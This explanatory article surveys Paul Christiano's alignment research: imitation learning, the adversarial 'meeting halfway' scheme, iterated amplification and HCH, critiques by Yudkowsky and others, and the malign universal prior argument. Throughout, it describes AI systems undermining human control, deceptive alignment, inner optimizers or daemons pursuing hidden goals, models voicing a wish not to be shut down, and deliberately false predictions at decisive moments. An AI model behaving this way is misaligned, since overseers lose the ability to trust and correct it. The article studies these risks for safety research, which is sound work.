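# Paul Christiano on imitating humans, amplification and malign learned models

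## Why copy a human, and why exact copying fails

Paul Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee. Much of his early work concerns a proposal to build capable AI by training it to copy people.

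In imitation learning, a developer trains a model to produce what a demonstrator would produce in the same situation. A translation program, for example, can learn from sentences people have translated. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, called imitation a dominant form of machine learning, though few researchers described their work that way. He pointed to object recognition systems, which copied human labellers, and voice transcription systems, which copied human transcribers.

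Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model to produce whatever scores highest on a reward signal. A program that learns a video game by trial and error, with points as its reward, may find tactics that no human showed it. Some may be brilliant and others may exploit a bug in the scoring, and the training rewards both alike. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that developers now train AI agents with RL to get as much reward as they can. He added that it had long seemed possible in theory that this would lead agents to undermine human control, and that recent incidents suggested the danger was more than theoretical.

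Either kind of training might also produce an inner optimizer (or mesa-optimizer), a process inside the trained model that searches for ways to reach some goal. Similarly, natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants, but it produced people who plan for their own goals and often use contraception.

Researchers still disagree about whether a model trained to copy people is safe. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator could threaten humanity with extinction. Christiano made one of those arguments in 2016, though he had also set out the case for safety.

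### The copycat

In *Against mimicry*, an essay from *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, Christiano considers a "copycat" system that works out how its user would act in any situation and acts the same way. He thought the idea was more sensible than it first looks, but ultimately seriously flawed.

A copycat is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It will not carry out an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. That rules out most possible catastrophes, and Christiano valued the argument's simplicity as much as its reach. Nobody has to write down human values or list forbidden acts, because the user's own conduct sets the limit.

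Christiano thought he could answer several obvious objections. One is that a person is never literally in an AI's situation, since a robot has motors and sensors while its user has hands and eyes. His answer is to imagine the user operating the robot by remote control, so that the user's commands have the same format as the robot's outputs. The user will still know things that the robot's sensors miss, but the model only has to predict the user's behaviour from the readings it does have.

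People are also bad at many tasks. Robotic controllers already perform movements that a human operator would find very difficult, and the gap will widen as AI gains abilities that people lack. Christiano only suspected that copying a person helped by an AI would solve this problem. The AI might handle basic motions while the person combines them into a complex task, and the record of their joint work would train the next system.

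A system that predicts a person can use any technique that helps, so prediction may be a less roundabout way to solve the person's problem than it seems. For example, if the person is going to follow a plan, a planning algorithm is a good tool for predicting which one.

Many safety researchers had passed over imitation because they assumed it could never exceed human ability. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano called this assumption plausible but not quite right, since demonstrators can themselves use AI, though he left open whether imitating them could make full use of an AI's abilities. He thought the main problem was that learning to imitate someone is often harder than reaching the same goal by other means.

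### Stacking blocks

*Against mimicry* illustrates this with a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human. In 95% of trials the human stacks the blocks in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock over a pile in a way nearly indistinguishable from the human's. What should the robot do if its only aim is to resemble the human?

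Christiano named three natural measures of resemblance. One is the chance that robot and human do the same thing in a given trial. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For each thing the robot might do, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the robot is to do it than the human, then average over the robot's behaviour:

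KL(robot ‖ human) = Σ R(x) ln [R(x) / H(x)]

Here R(x) is the probability that the robot does x, and H(x) the probability that the human does. The last measure is how hard it is to tell the two apart; take a judge who sees one trial, equally likely to come from either, and makes the best possible guess. His figures give these results:

| What the robot does | Chance of matching the human | KL divergence, robot to human | Judge guesses correctly |
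|---|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | 100% |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | 0.25% | infinite | 97.5% |
| Always fails | 5% | ln 20, about 3.0 | 97.5% |

The robot that always fails matches the human in one trial in twenty, when the human also fails. A slow success never matches, because the human never stacks slowly. In the KL column, any policy that sometimes stacks slowly has infinite divergence, because it gives positive probability to an act whose probability for the human is zero, making the ratio R(x)/H(x) infinite. Only constant failure has finite divergence. Failure has probability 1 for that robot and 0.05 for the human, so the divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20. The judge's guesses favour failure less sharply, since the mixed policy in the middle row ties with it, but slow stacking earns no credit there either.

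The order of the two distributions matters. The divergence from human to robot is infinite whatever the robot does, because the human usually stacks fast and the robot never can. Ordinary training on demonstrations minimises this divergence, but in practice the model never gives any act a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the model gives fast stacking some tiny fixed probability. The only other human act is the collapse, so the model scores best by putting all its remaining probability there, and the robot fails again.

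The user wants the robot to stack the blocks successfully and slowly, which the human never does. A guarantee that an imitator will do only what its user would do would rule this out. Christiano concluded that developers have no such guarantee and should not want one.

More demonstrations would not help, because the robot is limited by its arm rather than by its knowledge of the human. If the human never failed, the robot's behavior would be even harder to predict. Robot and human would then have no act in common, so all three measures would rate every policy equally badly, and the result would depend on accidents of how the system approximates behavior it cannot match. Christiano thought most realistic AI systems would be unable to mimic a person exactly in any rich domain, since a machine may far surpass people in some respects and fall short in others. He later explained that he had mostly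 been thinking of imitating a person working with AI helpers, which is harder than imitating an unaided human.

The obvious response is to give the system something to maximise. It could infer the human's goal from the demonstrations and pursue that (inverse reinforcement learning), or it could maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Christiano called this response sensible, and the only one that researchers really understood at the time. But it brings back the risks of maximisation that copying was meant to avoid, so he thought direct imitation was worth some effort to repair.

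### Meeting halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he proposed fixing this by having the human change too. This is meant for systems that can manipulate their users but can't yet imitate them. Such systems are too strong for a human to supervise simply by approving or rejecting their actions.

The scheme extends generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces samples and a second model tries to tell them from real data. Christiano calls the AI system in training Arthur. Another AI system, Eva, looks at two pieces of work and guesses which came from Arthur and which from Hugh, the human overseer. Hugh takes the place of the real data, but his work isn't fixed as ordinary data is. He must always accomplish the task, but within that constraint he tries to make his work look like Arthur's.

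In regular use, Arthur proposes an action and the system usually carries it out. Occasionally, at random or when a separate checking system suspects an error, the system pauses before acting. Hugh then studies the situation without seeing Arthur's proposal. He can question Eva to learn how it will judge, and call on other AI assistants, before proposing his own action. Eva receives both actions and guesses which is Arthur's. If Eva is right, it gets a payoff of +1 and Arthur gets −1. A wrong guess reverses these payoffs. Arthur chooses every action to maximise its expected payoff assuming this check will take place, so Hugh rarely has to step in.

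Suppose the block-stacking robot plays Arthur's role. At first Hugh stacks in 3 seconds, Eva learns that fast stacks are human, and Arthur loses every round. Hugh discovers this from Eva and slows down to 10 seconds. If Arthur now lets the pile collapse, Eva identifies it at once, because Hugh always finishes the task. If Arthur stacks slowly, Eva can only guess, and Arthur's average payoff rises from −1 to 0, so stacking slowly is now its best option, even though pure mimicry punished it.

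*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a similar example from a video game, in a comparison with a method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. A human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI player cannot learn to do. Eva may settle on the rule that whoever collects a star is human. The AI player may then chase stars it cannot get and end with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. Christiano proposes that the human inspect the rule, stop collecting stars and let Eva look for another difference.

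Arthur can learn a task this way only if Hugh and Arthur share some way of doing it. If training stalls while Arthur is still failing, Eva can tell the two apart, because Hugh succeeds by construction and the scheme assumes that Eva can tell success from failure. Eva's classifier then labels each possible way of doing the task "Hugh" or "Arthur", and neither can find a way that gets the other's label. Christiano says that the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can achieve the task when Eva can learn no such classifier.

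This intersection can be much weaker than either party. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, an AI restricted to what both can do cannot move at all. It is fair to object that the scheme discards what each does best. Christiano replies that an AI outside the intersection has no human-like way to do the task, so no method of this kind could do better. Reaching Arthur's full abilities would require a further process of building up from one trained system to the next, and Christiano was less confident in that process here than in his schemes based on human approval.

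Arthur's payoff depends on Eva's guess, and Eva's depends on whether that guess is right, so neither gains anything from effects on the world, such as a finished tower of blocks, money or influence. Only Hugh chooses actions for what they achieve, and Christiano thought this made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. Eva provides a second safeguard. Hugh would hardly ever do something disastrous, so if Eva could recognise a disastrous action, she would take it as a sign that Arthur had chosen it, and Arthur would lose the round.

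Much depends on Eva, because Hugh has to understand its judgments well enough to adapt to them. Experience with adversarial networks had also shown that the two competing models need roughly equal strength. The argument also concerns what the game rewards, and an inner optimizer in Arthur could play the game well to serve some other goal. No one could detect this from the payoffs alone.

### Imitation and human feedback

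At OpenAI, Christiano later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Some safety researchers thought RLHF was more dangerous than imitation. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) argued that they were probably wrong for equally useful models, though he was unsure. He suspected that the differences were small and wanted experiments to settle the question.

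In a 2023 comment, Christiano granted imitation one advantage over RLHF, for what he called a "simple reason". An imitator will not deliberately do what its demonstrator would not do, whereas RLHF may find very creative and possibly harmful ways to earn reward. This repeats the earlier argument for the copycat but adds the word "deliberately", because an imperfect imitator will still do things the human would not, though it will not seek them out.

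Christiano did not think this reason supported the broader case against RLHF. As he understood them, its critics feared that RLHF makes deceptive alignment more likely, meaning that a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some aim of its own. Some of them cited an experiment in which models trained with RLHF generated text expressing a desire not to be shut down. He did not consider their reading of the evidence reasonable, and said he knew of no precise statement of the worry or the argument for it.

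## Amplification and HCH

Christiano turned his idea of imitating a person who has AI helpers into a training method called iterated amplification. The helpers are copies of the model being trained, and the model learns to reproduce the work that the person and helpers do together. The person then works with copies of the improved model, which gives the next model better work to learn from.

### The training loop

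*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version of the loop for a model that answers questions. H is a human expert, X is the model, and Amplify^H(X) is H working with several copies of X.

1. H receives a question and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
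3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. This is the output of Amplify^H(X).
4. X trains to predict that output directly from the original question, without the intermediate steps. This is distillation.
5. The process repeats with the improved X as the assistant.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions H could answer alone. X learns to copy these easy answers. H can then break slightly harder questions into easy ones, and X learns the results. At each point Amplify^H(X) is a little more capable than X, and X learns to imitate it, so the target improves as X does. OpenAI described the hoped-for result as a fully automated system that solves complex tasks, even though training began with no direct signal for those tasks.

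Suppose a city must choose between two designs for a transit system. A model that copies people's verdicts copies their mistakes too, and a model that learns from results has to wait ten years for each data point. With amplification, H can ask some copies of X to estimate costs, others to look for risks, and others to work out which passengers each design would serve badly. H then decides how much each consideration matters, which involves values as well as facts. X is supposed to learn both together.

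The loop resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. Its neural network suggests moves, a slower search uses the suggestions to find better moves, and the network is trained to predict what the search will choose. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who won, amplification has no external score, and the only standard for a good answer is how H splits questions and combines the results.

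The method depends on H and several copies of X doing better than one copy of X. They don't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them.

A human could not supply every training example, so Christiano and colleagues added a second model, H′, which learns to imitate H's part of the work. H′ only has to learn how to choose subquestions and combine answers, which should take much less data than learning the whole task. Most of X's training examples come from H′ working with X.

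### Applying a permutation 64 times

One of the paper's test tasks shows why the loop can work. A permutation σ rearranges the numbers from 1 to 64. Write σ(x) for the place where x ends up after one rearrangement, and σ^k(x) for its place after k of them. H uses two rules:

σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

To find σ^64(x), H asks X for σ^32(x) and receives a number y. H then asks for σ^32(y), which is the answer. Questions about σ^32 split into questions about σ^16 in the same way, and six halvings (32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1) reduce the problem to single applications of σ, which H can look up.

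Splitting alone saves no work, because following every branch of a σ^64 question to the bottom takes 2^6 = 64 lookups, as many as applying σ one step at a time. Distillation reduces the work. Once X can answer σ^2 questions directly, a σ^4 question takes two calls to X. Once X has learned to answer those directly, a σ^8 question also takes two calls. Each round doubles the power of σ that X can handle, so six doublings are enough for σ^64. The experiment stopped at k = 63, which takes five splits.

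Errors can build up from one level to the next. If X were right 99% of the time about σ^32 and its errors were independent, H would be right about σ^64 only about 98% of the time, because both subanswers have to be correct. The paper's training curves show this pattern, with accuracy slightly lower at each further level.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy tasks. A hard-coded algorithm split the questions in place of the human. The problems grew from size 8 to size 64 as X improved.

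| Task | Question | How the algorithm splits it | Decompositions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is x after k rearrangements? | Apply half of them, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from other variables? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label does the group containing x carry? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
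| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all strings matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

The shortest-path task shows how little help H needs from X. To find the first step from x to y, the algorithm queries X with that same question. It gets a second candidate by querying X again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are real neighbours of x, it queries X for each one's distance to y and keeps the one that seems closer. The result is slightly better than X's first guess, and X trains on it.

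X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. The model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task, which the paper rounds to "tens of thousands". Amplification also used about twice as much computation per question, because it had to generate its own training answers.

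Needing fewer examples matters because human answers are expensive. But these tasks came with known, tidy decompositions, so the experiment could not show whether people can split up interesting real questions, or whether a model could learn the messy ways they would do it. The researchers also chose training questions that already covered every subquestion the algorithm would generate. And a permutation problem has one right answer that anyone can check, so the experiment gave no evidence on whether the process would preserve a person's values.

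### Summarising books

Christiano later co-wrote *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained models from the GPT-3 family on a messier task, summarising whole novels. These models could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, a few pages of text. Current models can take in a whole novel, so the study is now mainly of interest as a test of decomposition.

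A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. To judge a higher-level summary, they had to read only the summaries beneath it. Having people read the entire book would have cost more than 50 times as much per data point.

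For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, and human summaries sometimes received these scores too. But on average the model did much worse than people.

The study also compared imitation with RL on short passages. A model trained on 10,000 human summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one that imitated 20,000 human summaries, and people could make comparisons three times as fast as they could write summaries. Once the model was reasonably good, improving it through imitation took more human effort than improving it through RL.

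Many of the model's book summaries read like lists of events. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues suspected that summarizing a book piece by piece would always miss some themes. If resentment builds through dozens of small details, each may be too minor to include in its chapter summary, so the theme is missing from the final summary. Errors also compounded from one level of summaries to the next, and training on the full tree of summaries worked no better than training on its first branch.

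This was only part of Christiano's loop. The program always split books the same way, and the team did not distil the process into a single model that summarises a whole book directly.

### HCH and strong HCH

In January 2016 Christiano described an ideal version of the process. A man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later one of the scheme's main critics, came up with the recursive acronym.

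A person's "enlightened judgment" is what they would conclude if they could think for as long as they liked. Christiano thought HCH was the best available way to define this precisely, though he saw plenty of problems with it.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a nonprofit that studied how people break up problems, describes a setup in which each worker has 15 minutes. A worker who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 might ask one copy of themselves for 300 × 5,019 and another for 51 × 5,019, then add 1,505,700 and 255,969 to get 1,761,669. This is ordinary delegation when the number of workers is limited, and HCH is the case where it is unlimited.

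Each round of the training loop brings X closer to this ideal. Suppose X starts out useless, H always consults two copies, and distillation is perfect. After one round X matches one person, and after two rounds it matches a person with two assistants. After n rounds it matches a team of 2^n − 1 people, which is 1,023 people after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty.

In basic HCH, often called weak HCH, each copy can only receive a question, ask subquestions and return an answer. Strong HCH, as Ought describes it, also lets a person send follow-up messages to a copy that remembers the earlier exchange, and pass access to that copy on to others. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, adds a shared memory that all the copies can read and write. Someone who knows no calculus might struggle to design a rocket through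 weak HCH, but in strong HCH the copies could build up the missing knowledge in the shared memory. Zhu compared these copies to ants in a colony. By 2018, Christiano usually meant the strong version when he wrote "HCH".

A trained model doesn't have to resemble HCH internally. Distillation discards the tree of questions, and X may reach the same answers in a quite different way. Zhu stressed that the distilled agents in Christiano's plan are general RL agents, and that only the amplification step, in which many copies divide up a task, looks much like HCH. Zhu also admitted to still being confused about what it would mean for HCH to approve of such an agent's thinking.

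The plan can therefore fail because HCH itself gives bad answers, even if every copy were perfect, or because the trained model departs from HCH in a harmful way. Yudkowsky raised both problems in a 2018 critique, and Christiano replied to it point by point.

### Does a group of good people make a good system?

Christiano had described people who each live for one day and pass messages to one another by phone number, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but produces Chinese replies by following written rules. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand Chinese even though the man does not. By the same reasoning, a system could pursue bad ends even though everyone inside it is good. If kind people operate the parts of a computer by hand, their kindness has no effect on the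 program, because none of them knows what the program is doing.

Christiano replied that he was not relying on the idea that good parts make a good whole. In his view, misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures, where something in the system searches for ways to reach a goal its users do not share. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing that kind of search, and repeat.

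Yudkowsky doubted that this could produce advanced abilities. He imagined agents who know only arithmetic and can learn algebra within their one day. Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks, requires a real understanding of calculus, so he thought these agents could invent it only by operating a larger intelligence that they did not understand. If that intelligence searched for outputs the agents would approve of, he expected it to manipulate them.

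Zhu argued for the other side. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 IQ points makes progress 100 times slower. Then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove it in two billion years (2,000 × 100³). The argument assumes that a slower thinker can always reach the same result with more time, and Yudkowsky's example directly challenges that assumption.

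Christiano conceded that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, in which case "we're back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can break up intellectual work, and proposed settling it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. The permutation experiment does not settle it, because the researchers already knew how to split each task. The book summaries give Yudkowsky some support, because the model missed things a reader of the whole book would have seen, though these were failures of competence, not motive.

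Zhu described how a failure of motive might begin. One group of agents, asked to raise YouTube's revenue, decides that more views would help. Another group sets out to raise views without knowing why, and counts each view three times. Ought suggested letting workers inspect the whole tree of questions to find such problems, but noted that this may require the same skill at piecemeal reasoning that the tree is meant to supply.

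### Exact and inexact copies

Yudkowsky's other main objection to the copying was that training can reward a visible result X but cannot easily rule out hidden side effects. He called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. For example, it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals.

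An exact copy of a person would escape the problem, because its outputs would have only the properties of the person's outputs. Yudkowsky was excited about Christiano's approach for this reason. But imitating someone exactly can be harder than outperforming them. Beating Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, takes less skill than playing so much like him that no scholar could tell the difference. An AI that could copy a person exactly would therefore have to be extremely capable, and its developers would need some way to trust it before they had the safe system it was supposed to help them build.

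A weaker AI could make a rougher copy of a human, but whether that copy could be trusted would depend on how it differed from the original. Yudkowsky would have trusted a copy that behaved exactly like Christiano with 5 fewer IQ points, but not one that merely passed for human in conversation, since it could do harm in any way that people fail to notice.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem but was not plausible, and he said his plan did not depend on it. A stronger overseer would examine how the new model reaches its decisions and look for harmful side effects. Zhu explained that this overseer is many copies of the previous model working together. The distilled model is stronger than the previous model but weaker than the group, so the group can audit it. Such audits take a lot of resources, so they would be random and the penalties severe.

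The plan also needs a way to make the model reliable when no one is checking. Christiano accepted that oversight and reliability were both hard, and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed. If both worked, an imperfect copy would make many mistakes but would not use its abilities against its users. Imitation would then serve mainly to get each new model started, and most of the safety would have to come from elsewhere.

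### Augmentation and distillation

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, working with Abram Demski, proposed a related scheme called adversarially robust augmentation and distillation. Wyeth considered HCH and iterated amplification unstable and wanted to replace the amplification step. A person consults a separately trained AI adviser that is only slightly more intelligent than the person, and a strict protocol limits which advice the person may use. A new model then learns to imitate the person and adviser together, and takes the person's place in the next round. Wyeth relied on Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation to support the safety of this last step.

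Wyeth illustrated the protocol with a bet. A person can take $6, or draw one of ten coded numbers and win $10 if a certain binary digit of the decoded number is 1. Without help the bet is worth $5, so the person should take the $6. An untrusted adviser then decodes five of the numbers and shows that all five win. The person should still be wary, since the adviser may have left out the other five because they lose. But suppose those five use a code that the adviser provably cannot break. Then the adviser cannot have left them out for being losers, so each has an even chance of winning. The bet is now worth 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $5 = $7.50, and the person can accept it without trusting the adviser.

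The example depends on knowing what the adviser cannot compute. Wyeth later came to doubt that the scheme was workable, partly because a large language model may have done a lot of relevant computation during training, which makes its limits hard to establish.

In the comments, the researcher Steven Byrnes raised a different objection, arguing that imitation can capture a snapshot of a person but not how that person learns over months. Suppose AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing itself, reaches grandmaster level, and another network trains on the full record of its improvement. Byrnes did not believe this network could continue improving to far beyond human level without further training. Wyeth agreed about current networks, but thought a future imitator could do it if it could also play about as many games.

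Developers could add a separate learning process, but Byrnes pointed out that the safety argument for pure imitation would then no longer apply. If a Pac-Man program first copies players who are kind to the ghosts and then trains to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind. Wyeth replied that he wanted a better imitator, one that keeps learning because the person it imitates would keep learning. He acknowledged that imitation was not yet faithful enough for this.

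## How a model trained to predict could turn malign

Iterated amplification and Wyeth's variant both train a model to predict what a person would do, with or without helpers. In 2016 Christiano argued that prediction could go wrong even with unlimited computing power and a theoretically ideal method. His example was Solomonoff induction, which rests on the universal prior. Take every program that a simple computer could run, and give a program of L bits the weight 2^−L, so that each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string x is then the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

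P(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p)), over every program p whose output begins with x

After seeing 0101, the predictor scales P(01010) and P(01011) so that they add up to 1. No computer can carry out the full sum, but in theory the method does nearly as well in the long run as any predictor a computer could run.

### The universal prior argument

Suppose someone feeds this predictor the data from a camera and relies on its predictions for important decisions. Christiano's argument then runs as follows:

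1. Only length counts against a program. One that simulates a universe for billions of years can still be very short.
2. The honest program simulates our universe and reads off what the camera records. It must state the laws of physics and also pick out one camera on one planet, which takes many bits.
3. Other short programs simulate worlds with simple laws where intelligent life evolves and spreads. Christiano guessed that a Turing machine (a minimal abstract computer) with two to four internal states could produce such a world.
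4. Inhabitants who work out their own physics may realise that their world contributes to the universal prior. Some may want to sway whoever relies on it.
5. They find the simplest ways to read data out of their world, and write a message there. The message copies a data stream on which someone elsewhere bases important decisions.
6. While the copy matches the real data, programs that read the message keep their weight. At a decisive moment the inhabitants write something false, and the predictor repeats it.

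The outcome depends on which program is shorter. The lengths below are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Part of the program | Honest program | Program with inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the simulated world | 300 bits | 100 bits |
| Where to read the output | 200 bits | 40 bits |
| Which data stream the inhabitants happen to copy | none | 350 bits |
| Total | 500 bits | 490 bits |

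Both programs fit the data so far, so their relative weights depend only on their lengths. The ratio of their weights is 2^−490 / 2^−500 = 2^10 = 1,024, or odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the program with inhabitants. If the honest program were 10 bits shorter instead, the odds would favour it by the same amount. Even if there were only a 1% chance that the inhabitants would try the scheme, their program's 10-bit advantage would shrink by about 6.6 bits, leaving odds of about 10 to 1 in its favour.

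The inhabitants don't know which stream a given predictor is watching, so they pick one at random, and the 350 bits reflect how unlikely they are to pick this camera. They can save bits by choosing only among streams that matter. If one stream in a quadrillion is used to make an important decision, ignoring the rest saves about 50 bits. They can also focus on predictors whose programming language makes the inhabitants' own world short to describe. Mark Xu, who restated the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, guessed that one universe in a million to one in a billion would use such a language, which saves another 20 to 30 bits.

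Xu also estimated how many bytes it would take to specify a world with life, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The rules, a starting pattern and a way of reading one cell came to about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. Singling out an important decision made with the prior would take at least a megabyte, so the bytes needed to specify life would be a tiny part of the total. But Xu only guessed that a starting pattern on an 8-by-8 grid could lead to intelligence. Also, every program that fits the data, including the honest one, has to account for the megabyte.

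### Cohen's reply and Christiano's story

Michael Cohen replied in 2021 that the inhabitants could not carry out step 5. In Cohen's formal version, a machine computes its world on work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape, which nothing in that world can observe. For every machine that writes a 1 in some state, an equally weighted machine writes a 0 instead. The inhabitants therefore can't tell which places in their world affect the output, or what a mark there would mean.

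Christiano answered with a story about a very old civilisation that discovers that a Turing machine with 22 states describes its physics. It has simulated many other civilisations, and knows that perhaps one in a million uses something like Turing machines to define a universal prior. It devotes a tiny fraction of its resources to sending messages through every channel it can think of, including extreme high-energy experiments, patterns of star-sized clumps of matter and vast numbers of cameras, but never finds out whether any of this works.

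The inhabitants can guess how their signal will be read, because a program that reads it differently will contradict the record and be ruled out. Suppose the camera has recorded 0110 and the inhabitants want the next prediction to be 1, so they write 01101. A program that reads their signal correctly outputs 01101, which fits the record and predicts a 1. A program that swaps the two symbols outputs 10010, which contradicts the record at the first bit, so it loses all its weight and can't push the next prediction towards 0.

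This deals with the symmetry between 0 and 1, but leaves open how many bits it takes to specify a lucky reading. Christiano supposed, for illustration, that a fraction 2^−1000 of the ways to read data from a world pick out a particular camera, while 2^−600 pick out the world's highest-energy events. He was confident that the gap was very large, though he derived neither number.

Cohen also argued that inhabitants who thought they were living in a simulation would avoid false predictions, since an error might end it. Christiano replied that nobody has to run the simulation, because the prior's user might only reason about it in the abstract. He acknowledged that this creates another difficulty, since the inhabitants then have a reason to act only if their choices are suitably connected to what a distant reasoner concludes about them. If no civilisation thinks this way, the argument fails.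 He was most uncertain about whether any would be motivated to try.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the related problem that nobody can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program cannot strictly use it or simulate anyone who does. They would have to target people who use some approximation, and the argument would have to hold for that approximation too.

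Much of the later exchange concerned a program that selects an important data stream directly, with no inhabitants to lie about it. Cohen estimated that this would take 30 bits. The route through inhabitants would take 96:

- 18 for life to emerge
- 18 for it to emerge before the output begins
- 40 for a correct guess about the output
- 15 for a decision to copy important streams
- 5 for a decision to deceive

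Either route then needs the same number of extra bits to pick out the right stream. A gap of 66 bits would leave the malign programs with a negligible share of the weight. Christiano thought that any direct program would have a simpler counterpart that looks for signals the inhabitants had built. He also found Cohen's last two figures surprising, since together they imply that only one civilisation in a million would try. Both men were relying on intuitions about program length, and neither could calculate the answer.

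### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth once rejected the argument for a different reason. Wyeth reasoned that if an ideal predictor suspects it is in a simulation, people should suspect that they are too, and no attack has taken place. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth partly withdrew this objection.

Unlike people, Solomonoff induction doesn't start out assuming that whoever is making a prediction is part of the world. It doesn't favor data from a robot's camera over data from inside a star or a dust cloud, so it must use bits to specify that its data comes from a place with a thinking observer. A simulated world full of intelligent life supplies a short description of intelligence, which might save enough bits to make up for those needed to simulate that world.

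Wyeth still saw many obstacles. The other world must be simple, have a great deal of computing power and produce life fairly early, because a very late date may take too many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must care a lot about what happens in other universes. The hypothesis also becomes less likely as important moments pass without interference. Wyeth guessed that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, and was unsure whether the question matters for alignment at all.

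A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed a version that a computer could run, by limiting each program's length and running time. Its total prediction error would stay below a fixed number of bits, set by the length of the best efficient program. Another commenter objected that a program with goals could wait and make one false prediction when it mattered. Giving the true outcome a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds about 10 bits of error, so a limit of 500 bits allows fifty such errors.

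### Does the smallest circuit contain a daemon?

Neural networks have a fixed size and a limited amount of computation. Training one still involves an implicit prior, because many networks would fit the training data equally well. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argued that this prior is "wrong", in that networks need more data than they should and generalise in ways people don't endorse. He thought this was an alignment problem.

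In *Open question* (2018), Christiano considered a learner that prefers programs that need little computation. He asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that predicts his behaviour to some level of accuracy could be a daemon, an inner optimizer that predicts well because doing so serves its own goals.

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that predicts well could not be a daemon. If a daemon reasons that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could have that conclusion built in, with no reasoning that might later lead it to predict badly. The daemon must also contain a part that makes the predictions, and that part alone should be a smaller circuit.

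Turning this into a proof is hard. "Daemon" has no exact definition, and cryptography could scramble a daemon's parts so that no efficient procedure could separate the predictor from the rest. A proof would therefore have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to find it.

Christiano was "pretty convinced" that daemons were a real problem for Solomonoff induction. He suspected that they also arose in some more realistic processes, such as human evolution, but wrote that he didn't know whether the problem was real. He didn't think the circuit question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simple programs over merely fast ones. But he hoped answering it would produce ideas useful for harder cases.

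The researcher Wei Dai pointed out that evolution went wrong because it had too little computation. People could not work out from scratch how to leave the most descendants, so they evolved to want tasty food and allies. The smallest circuit for leaving descendants might also pursue such goals directly, even where they no longer helped it do so.

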